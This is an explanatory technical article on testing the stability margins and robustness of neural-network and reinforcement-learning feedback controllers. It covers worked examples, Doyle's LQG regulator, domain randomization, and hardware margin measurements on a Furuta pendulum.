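# Empirical stability and robustness testing of neural-network and reinforcement-learning controllers

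## Stability margins, and why a few step tests suffice only for a linear loop

A feedback controller measures some quantity of a machine or industrial process, compares the reading with a target, called the setpoint, and acts to reduce the difference. The machine or process under control is called the plant, and it could be a reactor, an aircraft or a pendulum on a motor. A disturbance is anything external that pushes the plant off target, such as a gust of wind or a colder feed. An operating point is a steady condition at which the plant can run, with a particular flow, temperature and composition. The policy is the rule that turns measurements into control actions. In most working controllers it is a formula with a handful of constants, but it can also be a neural network, a function with hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights. Reinforcement learning is one way to choose those weights.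 An algorithm runs the network on the plant, or more often on a simulator, scores each run with a numerical reward, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored better.

The plant and policy form a closed loop, which can perform badly even when neither is faulty. The usual cause is delay. A correction takes time to travel around the loop, so an aggressive controller keeps pushing after the error has gone and creates an error in the opposite direction. If the new error is larger than the old one, the oscillations grow exponentially (MIT OpenCourseWare, chapter on stability) until some limit in the equipment stops the growth. The loop then stays at that limit or enters a limit cycle, an oscillation of fixed size that continues indefinitely. A loop is stable at an operating point if it returns there after a small disturbance.

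High reward does not prove that a controller is stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) notes that the training objective, an expected cost over a finite-length run on a nominal simulator, does not by itself guarantee a stable loop in deployment. According to *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024), US Federal Aviation Administration regulations include gain and phase margins, but standard training gives neural networks no guarantees about the closed loop.

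### Gain, phase and delay margin

A linear plant under a linear controller responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time. The loop transfer function L gives both effects at every frequency ω. The gain |L(jω)| is the factor by which the wave's amplitude is multiplied on one trip round the loop, and the phase of L(jω) is the shift. Feedback subtracts the returning signal, so a wave that returns half a cycle (180°) late is in step with the original. If the gain at that frequency is exactly one, the wave continues indefinitely. The loop is then at the edge of instability, and the stability margins measure how far a loop is from this condition.

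*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the gain and phase margins by multiplying the loop transfer function L by a factor f, equal to one for the nominal model, and finding when 1 + f·L(jω) becomes zero at some frequency. For the gain margin, f is a positive number g. The loop is stable for every g between a lower limit below one and an upper limit above one, and unstable at both limits. For the phase margin, f delays the signal by an angle φ without changing its amplitude, and the margin is the smallest angle at which the loop becomes unstable. According to the lecture notes *Stability margins*, the phase margin can be read off a frequency plot by finding the gain crossover frequency, where the gain is one, and adding 180° to the phase there.

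Seiler and his coauthors analyze a loop with L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). Its upper gain margin is 3.6, so the real plant can respond up to 3.6 times as strongly as the model before the loop starts to oscillate, at 3.16 radians per second. The lower gain margin is zero, so reducing the gain does not destabilize the loop. The phase margin is 29.1°, at a crossover frequency of 1.78 radians per second.

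A pure delay of τ seconds leaves the size of a wave unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ radians. The longest extra delay that the loop tolerates follows directly:

delay margin = phase margin in radians ÷ gain crossover frequency

For the loop just described, the delay margin is 0.508 ÷ 1.78, or about 0.29 seconds. Because the phase margin is divided by the crossover frequency, a loop with a higher crossover can tolerate much less delay even when its phase margin is similar. In an exercise from *Delay and delay margin*, a loop with a phase margin of 100° at 0.5 radians per second tolerates 3.49 seconds of delay. Raising the gain tenfold moves the crossover to 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin by only 15°, but the tolerable delay falls to 0.296 seconds.

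The required stability margins are set by convention. Seiler and colleagues give ±6 dB (a factor of two either way) and 45° as typical requirements. O'Reilly's *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°. Technion's *Introduction to Control* gives a rule of thumb of 6 to 12 dB and 45 to 60°, but warns against taking the numbers too seriously, since a loop can have infinite gain and phase margins and still be very close to instability. Each margin measures tolerance to a change in gain or phase alone. Seiler and colleagues show a loop with 45° of phase margin and gain limits of 0.2 and 2.1 that a small combined change in gain and phase destabilizes. They expect this problem mainly in automated design over a rich class of controllers, because an optimizer may improve both classical margins while reducing the tolerance to combined changes. Training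 a neural network is a search of this kind. The disk margin measures tolerance to simultaneous changes in gain and phase, so it can reveal this weakness.

### Superposition

In a step test, the engineer changes one input by a fixed amount, holds everything else steady and records the output until it settles. If the loop is linear and its properties do not change with time, one clean record is enough to determine how the output responds to any change in that input.

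A few step tests suffice for a linear loop because of superposition. The response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone, and multiplying an input by some factor multiplies the response by the same factor. If s(t) is the response to a step of size one, a step of size five gives 5s(t), so testing with the larger step adds no information. A pulse that begins at time zero and ends at time three is a step up followed by a step down, so its response is s(t) − s(t − 3). Any sampled input is a staircase, which is a sum of scaled and shifted steps, so its response is the sum of the step responses scaled and shifted in the same way. The engineer can also compute the closed-loop transfer function T from the response to a setpoint step and, if the controller acts on the difference between setpoint and output, recover L = T/(1 − T) and read the margins from it.

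Willems' fundamental lemma is a sharper version of this claim. It states that one recorded trajectory of a linear system describes every other trajectory the system can produce, provided that the input was varied enough. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the exact condition. Overlapping windows of the recorded input form the columns of a matrix, and if the rows of that matrix are linearly independent, the input is persistently exciting of an order equal to the window length. To describe all trajectories of length L, a system with n internal states needs an input of order L + n. For a plant with one input and three states, and trajectories of ten samples, 25 samples can be enough. A step input meets the condition if the record includes enough rest before the step, but a constant input does not. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension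 to Multiple Datasets* (2020) proves that several short tests also suffice if they are collectively exciting enough.

These results depend on conditions that real plants meet only roughly. The input must be able to reach every internal state. Wafi similarly cautions that an unstable internal mode can cancel out of a transfer function and not appear in the measured response. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) states that the lemma is exact only without noise. With noise, the engineer repeats the test and averages the results, and a step is then a rather poor input because it puts little energy into the high frequencies near which the margins are often read. Actuators must also stay below their limits, because doubling the command to a fully open valve changes nothing.

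A nonlinear policy makes the loop nonlinear, so a few step tests no longer suffice. *Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) illustrates why with a system whose output depends on its last two inputs. If the system is linear, its output forms a plane over those inputs, and a few points determine the whole plane. A nonlinear system can instead produce a surface of any shape, and measurements on one part of it carry no information about the rest. The paper therefore recommends testing across the whole domain of interest and never extrapolating, unless physical knowledge supplies the shape.

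In *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting*, Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon (2016) tested how a linear model extrapolates, using an electronic circuit that behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They drove the circuit with random signals of constant strength, split the data into ten records of 8,692 points, and fitted a linear model, which reproduced the output reasonably well. They then slowly increased the signal strength. The model still worked up to the original strength but failed completely beyond it, with very large errors. Even at the original strength, the scatter between the ten fits was about 4 dB (a factor of 1.6) larger than the theory predicted, so the computed error bars were too narrow.

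### A loop that passes every small test

The same failure fits into a loop small enough to check by hand. The plant has one state, x, which the controller reads and corrects once per sample:

next x = 0.8x + u

The setpoint is zero. With no control action the plant loses a fifth of any deviation at each sample, so it is stable on its own. Suppose that training has produced the following policy:

- u = −0.3x, for x between −2 and 2
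- u = −2.5x + 4.4, for x above 2
- u = −2.5x − 4.4, for x below −2

The pieces join without a jump (at x = 2 both formulas give −0.6). The ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and four ReLUs reproduce this policy exactly.

Linearization replaces a nonlinear policy or plant with its slope at one operating point. Here the policy's slope at zero is −0.3, so the loop near zero is next x = 0.5x, and any small deviation halves at every sample. If the loop gain changes by a factor g, the linearized loop becomes next x = (0.8 − 0.3g)x, which is stable for every positive g below 6. That upper gain margin, about 15.6 dB, is far above all the rules of thumb. The phase margin is 124° at a crossover of 0.251 radians per sample, which gives a delay margin of 8.65 samples, so the linearized loop remains stable with eight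 extra samples of delay and becomes unstable with nine. Step tests are consistent with this linear model. A sustained disturbance of 0.5 moves x smoothly to 1.0, and one of 0.9 moves it to 1.8 along the same curve, scaled by 1.8. An engineer who assumed the loop was linear would accept the controller on these results.

Beyond x = 2, the loop follows next x = −1.7x + 4.4, and the controller overcorrects, turning a large positive x into a large negative one. The size of x stays the same from one sample to the next when 1.7x − 4.4 = x, which gives x = 4.4/0.7, or about 6.29. Two starts on either side of this value behave as follows.

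| Sample | Start at 6.2 | Start at 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.20 | 6.40 |
| 1 | −6.14 | −6.48 |
| 2 | 6.04 | 6.62 |
| 3 | −5.86 | −6.85 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 7.24 |
| 5 | −5.07 | −7.91 |
| 6 | 4.22 | 9.04 |
| 7 | −2.77 | −10.98 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 14.26 |

The loop drops into the inner zone and settles when it starts from 6.2, but diverges when it starts from 6.4. The first few samples of the two runs are hard to tell apart, so a tester who stopped early could misread either. The set of starting states from which a loop returns to its target is its region of attraction, and for this loop it is the interval from −6.29 to 6.29. A linear loop has no such boundary, because if it recovers from a push of 0.1, it also recovers from a push of a million.

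The gain margin of 6 is equally misleading. If the actuator responds 20% more strongly than the model predicts, the loop near zero becomes next x = 0.44x. Small deviations then die out faster, so the change looks like an improvement in a small step test. Further out, however, the loop becomes next x = −2.2x + 5.28, and the region of attraction shrinks from 6.29 to 4.4. When the gain is multiplied by g, the edge of the region lies at 4.4g/(2.5g − 1.8). It is at 2.75 for a doubled gain and reaches 2 only at g = 6, where the linearized loop also fails. The measured gain margin therefore depends on where each run starts: it is 6 for starts at x = 1, about 1.74 for starts at 3, and 1.11 for starts at 5. Lowering the gain enlarges the region, and at 0.72 of the nominal gain or less, the loop no longer diverges from any start.

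The third failure can occur without a large initial x or any error in the model. It appears under a sustained disturbance of 1.5, which makes next x = 0.8x + u + 1.5. Scaling up the earlier step tests predicts that x will settle at 3.0, but 3.0 is outside the range those tests covered. The actual balance point is at 5.9/2.7, about 2.19, where the slope of the policy is −2.5, so any small deviation becomes 1.7 times as large at the next sample, with the opposite sign. From rest, x goes to 1.5, 2.25, 2.08, 2.37, 1.87, 2.43, 1.76 and so on. It stays between 1.65 and 2.5 and ends up alternating between about 1.81 and 2.41. The ripple might pass for noise on a chart of x, but the control action jumps between −0.54 and −1.61 at every sample, which would wear out a real valve quickly. Every disturbance up to 1.0 gives an ordinary response, and the oscillation begins just above that.

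### Limits known in advance and slopes found by looking

A loop without a neural network can also have a finite region of attraction that small step tests cannot reveal. One example is a plant that is unstable on its own, next x = 1.2x + u, with the linear controller u = −0.7x and a valve that limits u to between −1 and 1. The valve limit makes the loop nonlinear. Small deviations halve at each sample, as in the example above. At x = 5, the valve at its limit only just holds the plant in place (1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5), and beyond 5 the loop diverges.

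The difference is that the engineer can find the valve's boundary at 5 before any test, with a one-line calculation from the travel listed on its data sheet. Actuator limits sometimes even help. In the loop with the learned policy, a limit of ±11 on u would clip the overcorrection, and the state would return to zero from every starting point. With a limit of ±18, a start at 6.4 would lead to a permanent swing between 10 and −10 instead of divergence, a limit cycle of the kind MIT OpenCourseWare describes.

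Engineers also build controllers with several slopes on purpose. In gain scheduling, they choose a linear controller for each operating range and specify where each takes over. A trained ReLU network has the same structure, but nobody chose the ranges. For any input, some neurons are active and the others output zero. Each pattern of active neurons defines a region of the state space in which the policy is linear apart from a constant. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but in practice the number tends to be proportional to the number of neurons. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) examined these regions in policies for four simulated locomotion tasks, using networks of 32 to 192 neurons. Along the path of a finished policy for a running robot, the number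 of crossings between regions rose by about half during training.

Anyone with access to the network can compute its local slope exactly at any given state, but there is no list of the states worth checking. Cohan and colleagues counted regions along the paths that the policies took, which is a sensible place to begin, but this count omits any region those runs never entered. If the scalar policy's training runs had stayed within 2 of the target, the count would have missed the region where its slope is −2.5, and that slope would not have affected any reward.

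### Evidence that can take the place of margins

Wafi states that a linear margin can't be evaluated by substituting the network for the linear controller in the formula. An engineer can, however, linearize the policy around an equilibrium and compute a margin that holds for that equilibrium. In the scalar loop, this works well if the engineer thinks to linearize at 2.19 as well as at zero. The slope of −2.5 there shows that the operating point under a disturbance of 1.5 is unstable.

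An experimenter can also measure the margins directly from their definitions. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) multiply the control action by a factor, or feed the policy a delayed measurement, and look for the value at which the loop stops being stable. For a linear loop with one input and one output, their gain margin agrees with the textbook one, and the procedure needs neither a model nor a linear policy. They note that an experimenter can try only finitely many factors and delays, and that every run is finite while stability concerns behavior over infinite time. They also restrict the test to starts near the equilibrium, because the stability of a nonlinear system is generally a local property. The scalar loop shows how much this restriction matters.

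If the concern is an inaccurate model, the natural test is to repeat the run with a range of plant parameters, as with the 20% rise in gain. If the concern is a large disturbance, the test should map the region of attraction. Sometimes a proof can replace the mapping. In the scalar loop, |x| falls at every sample from any start with |x| below 6.29. This makes |x| a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady decrease proves convergence from all those starts. Another approach restricts what training can produce, so that stability need not be tested afterwards. *React to Surprises* (2025) aims to build classes of policies in which every member keeps the loop stable over a wide range of conditions, whatever the reward or training data. The restriction sacrifices some flexibility, though the method is designed to keep that loss small.

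With many state variables, a full map is impractical, so testers sample starting states at random. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) uses a theorem to predict stability near the equilibrium. For everything farther away, it runs the loop from 100,000 random starts and reports the fraction that diverged, with a 95% confidence interval. That fraction holds for the distribution of starts that the experimenter chose. A test of the scalar loop from 500 starts, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, would have about a 43% chance of showing no failures. Trials on the running plant include the real valves, delays and disturbances that every simulator leaves out or gets slightly wrong. They are also the most expensive tests, and operators have good reason to keep them well away from the conditions in which a controller might fail.

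## Doyle's regulator: a learned controller with high reward and almost no margin

The scalar loop in the previous section passed every test with small perturbations but failed with larger ones because its policy was nonlinear. High reward can hide a weakness even when the whole loop is linear, and control engineers have known the standard example since 1978.

The example concerns the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a common way to compute a linear controller from an objective. The engineer defines the objective as a weighted sum of the squared deviations of the plant's states and the squared control actions, then solves a matrix equation for the feedback gains that minimize it. LQR needs an exact reading of every state. With those readings, continuous-time LQR guarantees at least 60° of phase margin, and the loop stays stable if the gain falls to just above half its nominal value or rises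 by any factor.

Most plants have fewer sensors than states, and the sensors are noisy. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a model alongside the plant and correcting the modeled state after each measurement. The LQR gains act on this estimate, and the combination minimizes the expected cost under Gaussian noise. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that, with the filter added, the regulator has no guaranteed stability margins.

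Doyle's plant has two states, both unstable without control:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

The sensor reads only x₁, the noise w has intensity σ, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Suppose that the real actuator multiplies the command u by a factor m, while the filter's model assumes a factor of one. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), Doyle's stability conditions require

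1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both d and f exceed 4, so the upper limit is always below 1.0625. With q = σ = 60, both equal 10, and an actuator that is 1% too strong destabilizes the loop. Larger values of q and σ shrink the range towards zero. The filter causes this fragility because it predicts the state from the commands and the nominal actuator gain. A small error in that gain corrupts the estimate, which determines the next command.

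The plant isn't especially hard to control. The margins depend heavily on the noise, which pushes both states equally. If the noise acted only at the plant input, and the designer set the filter to expect very strong noise, the margins would approach those of LQR. Doyle also noted that margins can vanish on plants that are stable without control, and concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design.

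### Training on the same problem

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treated Doyle's problem as a reinforcement learning task. They sampled the plant every 0.1 seconds, which makes an uncontrolled deviation grow by about 10.5% per sample, and set both q and σ to 1,000. The reward was the negative of the LQG cost. Their policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable parameters, a form that includes the optimal LQG controller. The algorithm took 100 gradient steps towards higher reward from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best result.

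| | Optimal LQG controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain limits | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |
| Disk margin | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

On the scale used here, a disk margin of 1 means no tolerance, and a margin of 2 covers gain changes of up to a factor of two in either direction. The learned policy earned a high reward, with a cost only 8.3% above the lowest possible. But an actuator 1.1% stronger than the model would destabilize it, whereas controllers are usually required to tolerate a factor of two. The optimal controller has even less margin, so a search that came closer to the optimum would have made the policy less robust.

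Venkataraman and Seiler computed the reward and its gradient exactly, by solving a matrix equation for the long-run variance of the states, rather than estimating them from simulated runs. The small margins therefore cannot come from too few runs or noisy gradients. The exact calculation also makes the experiment a simplified version of reinforcement learning, because an ordinary algorithm would have to work from noisy estimates.

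### Why the reward doesn't reveal the margin

The reward is an average over runs on a plant whose actuator gain is exactly one. The learned loop has an infinite long-run cost at a gain of 1.011, but no training run uses that gain. More runs only refine the estimate of the cost at a gain of one, which the experimenters already knew exactly.

The cost weights in this problem make matters worse. With the published parameters, both loops reach their upper gain limit at zero frequency. Under the optimal controller, a constant signal returns from a trip around the loop in phase and at about 0.9993 of its original size. An actuator that is 0.07% too strong raises this factor to one. Beyond that, the two states drift slowly away from the target in opposite directions, so their sum stays close to zero. The cost weights the square of that sum by 1,000 and the square of the control action by 1, so a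 policy earns little extra reward by suppressing the drift.

Venkataraman and Seiler point out that the margins on Doyle's plant shrink as the process noise grows, so training with more noise does not help. A heavier penalty on the states also reduces the margins. Noise enters the loop from outside and does not affect whether a linear loop is stable, whereas an error in the actuator gain changes the loop itself. Because the loop is linear, a noise-free step test would have revealed the small margins.

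### Varying the actuator gain during training

Venkataraman and Seiler proposed multiplying the control action during training by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, redrawn for each round of data collection. The method needs no model and works on a simulator or a real device. If the plant has several inputs, each gets an independent perturbation.

The perturbation works because an unstable linear loop has an infinite long-run cost. With b = 0.1, a policy that fails at a gain of 1.011 is unstable for a large share of the possible perturbations, so its exact average cost is infinite and the optimizer must reject it. The experiments on Doyle's plant covered b = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 20 searches at each level. Both the disk margin and the cost increased with b, so adjusting this one parameter trades performance against robustness.

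The second plant was a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid-body motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped vibration at 10. The optimal LQG controller has four internal states, a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. The learned policy had only three internal states and six parameters, so the search could not have reached that controller. Across 25 searches without perturbation, the best policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085, or 4 to 18% above the optimum, but their disk margins ranged from 1.0131 to 1.31. Policies with similar rewards can therefore tolerate gain changes of anywhere from about 1% to about 30%, and an engineer cannot tell from the rewards alone how much a given policy will tolerate. Here too, larger perturbations raised both the disk margin and the cost.

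The method varies only the gain, so it gives no direct protection against extra delay, and Venkataraman and Seiler left its theoretical basis to future work. They computed every margin from the plant model, but an experimenter can also measure margins on hardware, as the pendulum example in the next section shows.

### Domain randomization and the average plant

Perturbing one gain is a simple case of domain randomization, which robotics researchers use widely to prepare policies in simulation for real machines. The experimenter chooses a probability distribution for the simulator's uncertain parameters, such as masses and lengths, and trains one policy on plants sampled from it. If J(K, θ) is the cost of policy K on a plant with parameters θ, training minimizes the average of J(K, θ) over the distribution, whereas robust control minimizes its worst-case value over a set of plants. Nguyen-Le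 and Matni (2026) write in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that robust control provides guarantees that domain randomization largely lacks, but is often too cautious, and that domain randomization is easier to run on parallel hardware.

Minimizing the average cost and minimizing the worst-case cost can favor different policies. Suppose policy A has a cost J of 10 on 99 plants and 100 on one more, while policy B has a cost of 12 on all of them. A has the lower average, 10.9 against 12, but B has the far better worst case, 12 against 100. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate objective, the entropic risk, on a simulated pendulum. The entropic risk is (1/t)·log of the average of exp(tJ), which approaches the average cost as t goes to zero and the worst case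 as t grows. In the example, B's entropic risk is 12 for every t, while A's is 11.4 at t = 0.01 and 12.5 at t = 0.02, so the preferred policy changes from A to B between those values.

The exact average excludes any policy that is unstable on a positive fraction of the distribution, for the same reason as with Doyle's plant, but training usually uses a finite sample. If a policy is unstable on 1% of the plants, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 37% of the time, and the sample average will look ordinary. Random sampling can also be used as a test after training, as in the parameter sweeps on a stirred-tank reactor in a later section.

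### Few experiments and many

The distribution often comes from experiments on the real plant. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee et al., 2025) compares three ways of designing a controller from N experiments on an unknown linear plant. All three start from the same least-squares estimate of the plant's parameters. Certainty equivalence computes the LQR controller as if the estimate were exact. Robust control minimizes the largest excess cost over a confidence region around the estimate. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a uniform distribution on that region.

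When the number of experiments N is large, the proven bounds on excess cost fall in proportion to 1/N for all three methods. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization attain the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. The bound for robust control is looser because it treats every parameter as if it mattered as much as the worst one. If errors in three parameters contribute 10, 1 and 1 to the excess cost, the bound is proportional to 12 for the first two methods and to 30 for robust control. Fujinami and colleagues believe this gap is real, but they have not proved that robust control can do no better.

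With few experiments, certainty equivalence can fail outright. In one example from Fujinami and colleagues, the true plant is next x = 1.05x + u, the estimated coefficient is 1.01, and the cost function heavily penalizes control. The LQR controller for the estimated plant is u = −0.0424x. It multiplies the state by 0.968 per sample on the estimated plant, which is stable, but by 1.0076 on the true plant, so the state slowly diverges. A robust controller designed for any range between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true coefficient stabilizes the true plant. Fujinami and colleagues also proved a general version of this advantage, in which robust control may need far fewer experiments before its bound applies.

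They could not prove the same for domain randomization. Their theorem requires even more experiments for it than for certainty equivalence, because they could not rule out a policy that does well over most of the region and very badly near the true plant. The evidence for domain randomization when data are scarce comes from simulations of a three-state plant with 500 random seeds, in which domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the plant with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more experiments, domain randomization overtook robust control and matched certainty equivalence. The analysis also assumes that the true plant belongs to the modeled family, which would be false if the simulator omitted a vibration or a delay.

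### From sampled plants to all plants

A low average is useful only if training can find it. In *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches the best policy for a fixed sample of plants, provided that the plants are close together. Even in the most favorable case, the proof requires the matrices describing any two plants to differ by no more than two parts in a million. In simulation, training converged with much larger differences, on a pendulum whose mass and length each varied by 25% either way. On a real rotary pendulum with roughly known parameters, the randomized controller also succeeded more often than an LQR controller computed from the same rough values.

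A fixed sample of plants introduces its own error, and the proven bound on that error halves only when the number of plants quadruples. Nguyen-Le and Matni avoid this error by drawing new plants at every gradient step. They proved that their method converges to the optimum for the whole distribution, again provided that the plants are close together and the starting policy stabilizes all of them. In their simulations, the method produced better and more consistent controllers than training on a fixed sample with the same amount of computing.

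For some sets of plants, no policy in a given class can stabilize every plant, however long training lasts. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + uₜ, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A memoryless linear policy uₜ = kxₜ needs k between −2.1 and −0.1 when a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a is −1.1, so no single k stabilizes both plants. The policy uₜ = −0.21xₜ₋₁, which uses the previous state, does.

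None of these convergence results certifies a policy on plants outside the sample. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) adds that certificate to training. The method divides the set of possible plants into cells and finds for each cell a region of states that the loop is guaranteed to shrink at every time step. It then restricts training to policies that pass this test in every cell, so each policy it produces stabilizes every plant in the set, not just the sampled ones. The cells are needed in a two-state example whose one uncertain parameter lies between 0 and 1. The loop is stable at every fixed value of the parameter, but no single region shrinks for all values. With the interval divided into four cells, Modares finds a region for each that shrinks by at least 0.5% per time step.

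## A pendulum on the bench: measuring gain and delay margins by experiment

An experimenter can measure the margins on real hardware, without a model, by degrading the loop until it fails. This requires only a few lines of software and no access to the policy's weights. The software multiplies every command sent to the motor by a factor, or stores past measurements and gives the policy the one from d seconds ago.

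With a nonlinear policy, the result depends on whether the gain factor multiplies the measurement or the policy's output. In the scalar loop used earlier, doubling the output leaves the start of the policy's steep section at x = 2, whereas doubling the measurement moves it to x = 1. Delaying the measurements has the same effect as delaying the commands, apart from the first moments of a run, if the measurements are the policy's only inputs and all of them are equally late. During the first d seconds, no old measurement exists, so the software must give the policy a substitute. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of robustness tests for reinforcement learning, repeats the measurement taken at the reset. It also interpolates between stored measurements, so the delay need not be a whole number of control steps.

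### The search procedure

Turchetta and colleagues applied this method to a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings freely from the arm's end. The controller moves the arm to keep the pendulum upright. Since the upright position is unstable, the pendulum falls if the control action is too weak, so the loop has a lower gain margin as well as an upper one. Each policy is a linear feedback with four parameters, which sets the motor voltage to a weighted sum of the arm and pendulum angles and their estimated angular velocities. An engineer with a good model could have computed the policies' margins near the upright position directly. The procedure would work the same way on a neural network, but this experiment did not test one.

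To test one delay, the experimenter resets the pendulum close to upright and runs the loop for 5 seconds. The first four seconds let the initial transient die out. The run passes if, throughout the last second, the arm stays within 8° of its target and the pendulum within 4° of vertical. A delay counts as tolerable only if five independent runs all pass. The experimenter finds the largest tolerable delay by binary search, testing the middle candidate, discarding the half that the result rules out, and repeating. With 15 candidate delays, this takes four tests, or 20 runs and 100 seconds of balancing. The gain search works the same way.

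Turchetta and colleagues then used the margins as a training objective. They chose 200 sets of parameters to test in simulation using Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next trial. For each set, they averaged the reward over ten runs and measured one margin. The controllers that no other trial had beaten on both reward and margin formed a trade-off curve, and the researchers picked one near its bend. They repeated this process to obtain five controllers for each of three objectives: reward alone, reward with delay margin, and reward with lower gain margin. They measured delay margins only in simulation, but measured lower gain margins both in simulation and on the real pendulum.

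Some of the 5-second runs wrongly indicated that a controller stabilized the pendulum. Turchetta and colleagues found this when they simulated the controllers with good delay margins for longer, and they discarded the ones that failed. Such errors do more harm in optimization than in a single test, because optimization favors the controllers with the highest measured margins, including any whose margins were overestimated.

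### Results on the real pendulum

The fifteen controllers trained in simulation then ran on the hardware, five times each in four scenarios. A run failed if the pendulum tilted more than 20° from vertical.

| Trained in simulation for | Standard | Motor noise | Sensor noise | 2 g added to the pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 80% failed | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
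| Reward and lower gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the standard scenario, the failed runs of the reward-only controllers lasted 0.92 seconds on average, and those of the delay-margin controllers 4.61 seconds.

Each percentage comes from 25 runs of only five controllers. The 80% failure rate would recur if four of the five reward-only controllers failed every time and the fifth never did, in which case repeating the runs added almost no information. Even 25 independent runs without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 11%. Still, the gap between 80% and zero is large and appeared in all four scenarios.

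Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the lower gain margin worked better than the delay margin because its measurements were less noisy. It may also have worked better because friction and extra mass make the arm accelerate less for each volt. This resembles a drop in gain, which the search had selected these controllers to tolerate. On the heavier pendulum, 84% of the delay-margin runs failed and none of the gain-margin runs did, which fits this explanation. A different mismatch, such as a slow sensor, might have reversed the ranking.

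In a separate experiment, they trained directly on the hardware, with 70 rounds of search and no simulator. They trained only one controller for reward alone and one for reward and lower gain margin, and again ran each five times per scenario. Both balanced a pendulum with 5 g added. The reward-only controller failed all five runs with 9 g added, after about 4 seconds on average, and all five with 10 g added and the pendulum lengthened by 8 cm. The gain-margin controller did not fail in either scenario. In the last scenario, with 5 g added and noise on both motor and sensors, neither controller failed, and the reward-only controller earned the higher average reward (−0.259 against −0.366). The paper's claim that the gain-margin controller was consistently better therefore holds for failures but not for reward.

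These trials show that selecting controllers by measured margin yields more robust ones, but not how accurate each measured margin was. Turchetta and colleagues offer no guarantee on the estimation error.

### Networks that set the gains of a classical loop

Shin, He and Tsourdos (2019), in *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design*, applied a similar test to a neural network, though only in simulation. The controller had to make a missile-like airframe, steered by tail fins, follow a commanded sideways acceleration. A network that commanded the fins directly learned poorly, because the airframe is unstable on its own and a small change in the command could upset it. They therefore kept a classical structure, the three-loop autopilot, which feeds back pitch rate and acceleration through four gains. The network sets those gains from the angle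 of attack, speed and height. With fixed gains the controller would be linear, but the network changes them during the flight, which makes it nonlinear.

To find the gain margin, Shin and colleagues inserted a factor k before the actuator that moves the fins and increased it until the loop became unstable. The margin in decibels is 20·log₁₀(k). For the phase margin, they inserted a delay Δt at the same place, increased it to the point of instability, and read the frequency f of the resulting oscillation from the plot. The conversion is

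phase margin in degrees = 360 × f × Δt

This is the delay-margin formula rearranged.

At heights of 6, 8 and 10 km, the autopilot had a gain margin above 6 dB and a phase margin above 45°, the typical design criteria. Shin and colleagues state the results as these two inequalities and say that other set points gave similar ones. The conversion from delay to phase assumes a linear loop at a fixed operating point, but in these tests the missile's speed was changing and the oscillation moved the angle of attack, which made the network change the gains. The experiment measured the delay, so that is the safer figure to report. They also defined the gain margin only as a tolerance to increases. For an airframe that is unstable without control, an engineer would also want to know how far the gain can fall before the loop becomes unstable.

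Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, also let a network choose gains, here from a list of 81 settings for a simulated quadcopter. A single mathematical function certifies that the vehicle stays within set bounds however the network switches between settings, provided that the model is exact and has no delay. The team compared this policy with a second network whose 81 settings were each stable but had no shared certificate. Without added delay, both kept the vehicle safe in every run, with similar hovering errors. When measurements arrived 60 ms late, the first policy remained safe in all 200 runs and the second in only 2%. At 100 ms no policy was safe, so the first policy's delay limit in these tests is between 60 and 100 ms.

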